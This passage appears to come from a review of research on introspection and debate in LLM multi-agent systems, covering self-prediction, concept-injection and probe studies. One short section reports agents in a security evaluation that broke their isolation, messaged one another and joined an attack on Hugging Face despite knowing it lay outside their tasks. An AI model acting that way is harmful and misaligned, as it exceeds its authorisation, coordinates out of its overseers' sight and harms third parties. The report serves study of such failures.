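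*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied the same categories in case studies of agent groups that estimated probabilities. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, as in the debate experiments where agents abandoned right answers. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence. Individual cases like these don't establish how common such failures are.

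### Communication without restraint

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages during a security evaluation, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so communication among agents does not guarantee that they will restrain one another. The incident does not test a debate or supervision protocol designed to prevent such behaviour, because the agents organised themselves without authorisation.

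## Direct tests of introspection

Language models can describe how they reached an answer, but the description can be false. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's description included jotting down words, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't read aloud, so it was probably imitating the accounts that human writers give. An agent in a debate may be doing the same when it writes that it has reconsidered its approach. To find out, researchers have to compare the model's report with its internal processes.

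### Two definitions

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They consider this definition lightweight because it doesn't require the model to have special access to its own states. The definition fits theories in which people understand themselves by applying their theory of mind to their own behaviour. Under this definition, a model could introspect by reading its own earlier messages.

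Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this is too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person then says they have a fever, the report is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that introspection must provide information about an internal state more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

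The difference matters in a debate because all the agents read the same messages. If B rereads its first answer, notices the word "perhaps" and correctly reports that it was unsure, it may satisfy the lightweight definition. But A and C could have drawn the same conclusion from that word.

### Guessing one's own temperature

Both pairs of definitions and experiments concern the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94 and 6 percent, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67 and 33 percent.

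Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They regard a correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affects the sentence and the sentence affects the answer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models, but varied the kind of sentence they requested. Whatever the actual setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. The models seem to have based their reports on the style of the sentence, which the prompt had largely determined.

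The researchers then showed the sentences and the requests that had prompted them to other models. The models that had written the sentences guessed the temperature no better than the others, and none did better than chance.

This is good evidence against the original example, but temperature is an unusually hard state to introspect on. The software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model may have no information about it except the tokens already chosen. The comparison also puts self-reports at a disadvantage, because the writers reported at the temperature under test, while the other models guessed at temperature 0.

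### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, the researchers asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked its prediction by separately giving it the phrase to continue.

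They first fine-tuned each model on its own answers to such questions, then fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model relied only on patterns in these examples, the second should have learned them equally well.

On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8 percent. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, with 49.4 percent accuracy against 36.6 percent. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent, still below Llama's 48.5 percent.

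In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not train it on questions about its new behaviour, but its predictions still matched that behaviour 35.4 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then extracts the property it was asked about. This would explain why the ability was limited to short responses. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Training models to predict their own behavior also did not clearly improve their ability to coordinate with copies of themselves.

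One of their negative results is relevant to debate. They trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent. Llama therefore had no privileged access to whether it would change its answer under pressure. Such self-knowledge might help an agent resist conformity. These models are now old, but the result shows that an advantage in predicting one kind of behaviour need not extend to another.

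### Stated judgements and actual probabilities

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out another explanation for a model's advantage in predicting itself, which is that two models may assign different probabilities to the same answers. A model that gives its most probable answer will tend to match itself better than it matches a different model, even if it has no special access to its own states. A fair comparison therefore needs a second model that closely resembles the first.

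They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The models had not been trained to introspect. In one experiment, the researchers used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns to the sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂:

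Δ*direct* = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated its stated preference from the probabilities of the possible answers. When a question showed both sentences, they averaged over both orders so that a bias toward the first sentence would not affect the result.

If a model can introspect on its probabilities, its stated preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than those of a similar model. The researchers did not find this. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. It was only 0.03 lower between unrelated models than within one model, and the difference was not significant for more similar pairs. After adjusting for how similar the models' direct preferences were, the researchers still found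 no advantage for a model paired with itself.

A second experiment tested the models on which of two words better continued a text, using 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. It again found no such advantage. The models generally did well on the grammar questions, so they didn't fail simply because they misunderstood the questions.

The test has little power when two models are almost identical. If their direct preferences correlate at 0.99, even a perfect report of one model's preferences will match the other's almost equally well. But if the models had based their reports on their own probabilities, the preferences of unrelated models should have matched those reports much less well than they did. Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

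*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. On its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, frontier models had privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to choose one output over another), and this ability emerged without explicit training. However, it did not automatically transfer between models or tasks, so success on the benchmark does not imply that a model can report why it changed its answer in a debate.

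### Concepts placed inside a model

Lindsey (2026) set stricter requirements for introspective reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A report must be accurate and depend on the state it describes. The model must not infer the state from its own earlier output, and it must represent that it is in the state before saying so. A model with an artificially strengthened tendency to say "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with that word without having recognised anything about itself.

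Lindsey tested this by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To represent a concept such as "dust", he recorded the activations produced by the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the result to the model's activations while it processed a different prompt, which explained that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it noticed one.

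Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and gave a coherent answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made Claude more likely to say yes. They did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions that Claude would normally answer with no. In another version, Claude could talk about any concept it liked if it had noticed nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to have noticed anything. Claude still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials.

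In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and Claude denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Very strong injections produced garbled text. When Lindsey asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

A separate experiment tested whether a model can distinguish words it intended to say from words inserted by someone else. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as its own if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into its activations before the reply. Its answer therefore seems to have depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed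 this effect most strongly.

These results are better evidence of access to internal states than a model's unprompted account of its reasoning, because Lindsey controlled those states. But they come from an artificial situation, and newer Claude models have since replaced the ones he tested. Even in successful trials, the models may have invented details, such as the claim that the thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

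### Whether an answer is right

The most useful self-knowledge for a group of agents would be whether an answer is likely to be right. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such information in three small models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the model's activations as it read the question. They trained other probes to predict the same model's correctness from a different model's activations. If the model has private information about its own chances of being right, the first probe should do better.

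On the complete tests, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. One reason is that models tend to get the same questions right. The two models in each pair were either both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics questions. A probe that perfectly predicted one model's successes would be right about the other model on about 80 percent of factual questions, without access to that other model.

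Ashuach and colleagues therefore also looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions, but still none on mathematics questions. The researchers suggest that each model retrieves facts from its own memory, so only its own activations indicate whether retrieval has worked.

The size of the factual advantage depends partly on this selection. When two models have opposite results, any sign that the second will succeed leads to a wrong prediction about the first, so the advantage would be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions. The probes also detect information that researchers can extract but the models may be unable to report, as do the token probabilities in the debate experiments.

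### Controlling an internal state

Bilal and colleagues' definition of meta-thinking includes regulating one's own thought processes. Lindsey found that models represented a word such as "aquariums" more strongly when he told them to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence. But the prompt named the word, so the models did not have to discover anything about their own states.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed this clue. It adapted a method from neuroscience in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score that depends on it. A model had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and try to maximise a score from 0 to 100. The model was not told that the score came from a probe that measured, for example, how positive its activations were. In a second condition, the score rewarded the opposite, and in a third it was random.

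Aoki and colleagues tested four open models and found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons. All the differences were small, and more than half of the significant ones came from the sentiment task. In one set of sentiment results, positivity rose over the turns even when the scores were random.

Some of the significant differences may not reflect deliberate control. A high score is good news, so reading one might make a model's activations more positive without any attempt to change them. Aoki and colleagues say that success in their test would be evidence of control, but failure would not rule out the ability. They do not attribute the weak results to the fixed sentence, because people in similar experiments learn to change their brain activity while looking at a fixed image.

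### What a group can do without introspection

In the ticket problem, any agent could check B's multiplication without knowing what had happened inside B. The results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that outside checks also work for mathematics more generally. If a model has no more information about its own correctness than a peer has, the peer can check the answer just as well, provided it is competent and does not share the model's mistake. However, the researchers trained the probes on many examples of the target model's successes and failures, which an agent in an ordinary debate does not have.

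Facts may be an exception. An agent that only weakly remembers a date may contain an internal sign of this that no other agent can see, and reporting it could help the group decide which answer to trust. But the advantage in the probe experiment was small, and the agent would have to turn the sign into an honest statement of confidence, which the experiment did not test.

### Asking debaters to ignore a colleague

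Some work on debate uses the word "introspection" in a different sense. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each agent contributes to a debate. The standard method is to rerun the debate without that agent, which takes a lot of computation. To reduce the computation, Cui, Yao and colleagues add one round to the original debate, in which they ask the other agents to disregard that agent's responses and answer again. They call this request an introspective prompt.

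They tested it with two old models, GPT-3.5 and Baichuan2-7B, and compared the group's accuracy with the prompt to its accuracy in a real rerun. A group of three scored 76.1 percent on school mathematics problems. Without its weak member, it scored 81.1 percent with the prompt, close to the 81.5 percent in the rerun. Without one of its strong members, it again scored 81.1 percent with the prompt, but 75.7 percent in the rerun.

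The prompt has agents answer the question again rather than report an internal state, so it does not test introspection. The named agent's messages also remain in the prompt and may still influence the other agents. Even a close match in accuracy could have come from the extra attempt, since agents often change their answers when researchers simply ask again.

A small change would turn this setup into a test of introspection. After a debate, researchers could ask an agent whether it would have given the same answer without C's messages, then rerun the debate without them to check. A second model would answer the same question about the agent from the transcript. If the agent predicted the result more accurately than the second model, that would be evidence that the agent had privileged access to C's influence on its answer.

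### Measuring the effect of the three setups

The method of Binder and colleagues could also test the larger claim that debate, supervision or theory of mind makes models introspect. Researchers would first measure a model's advantage over an observer:

advantage = accuracy of self-prediction − accuracy of the observer's prediction

They would then train copies of the model in debates, in supervisor-worker groups or on theory-of-mind tasks, and measure the advantage again. As a control, they would train another copy on self-correction, using the same questions and the same amount of computation. The observer would have to learn from new examples after each kind of training, because the model's behaviour would have changed.

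The following invented results, in percent, show why accuracy in self-prediction is not enough.

| | Self-prediction | Observer's prediction | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| After debate training | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| After self-correction training | 50 | 40 | 10 |

In this example, debate training improved the model's predictions of itself by 13 points and the observer's predictions of the model by 15, so the model had become more predictable rather than more introspective. The claim that debate improves introspection would have support if the model's advantage over the observer had risen to 20 points after debate and stayed at 10 after self-correction.

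The questions should include some on which Binder and colleagues found an advantage, such as properties of short answers, and some on which they did not, such as whether the model will change its answer when challenged. The observers should include a close relative of the model, as Song, Mahowald and Hu recommend. This could be a second copy trained the same way with a different random seed.

The experiment also needs a condition in which the advantage should rise, so that a negative result is informative. Training a model directly to predict itself could provide this condition. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a work on training small models to introspect, which could provide another.

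Lindsey's method could supplement these predictions. Researchers would inject concepts before and after the training and compare how often the model detected them. They would need about 300 independent trials each time to have an 80 percent chance of finding a rise in the success rate from 20 to 30 percent.

If the setup consists only of prompts, the observer needs to see the same text as the agent. Suppose an agent is 60 percent confident in its answer, sees that four others agree and raises its confidence to 90 percent. If such answers are right 90 percent of the time, the agent is well calibrated, but an observer could reach the same figure by counting the five matching answers. Better calibration after a debate is useful to people who rely on the answer, but it is evidence of introspection only if the agent's estimates are more accurate than the observer's.
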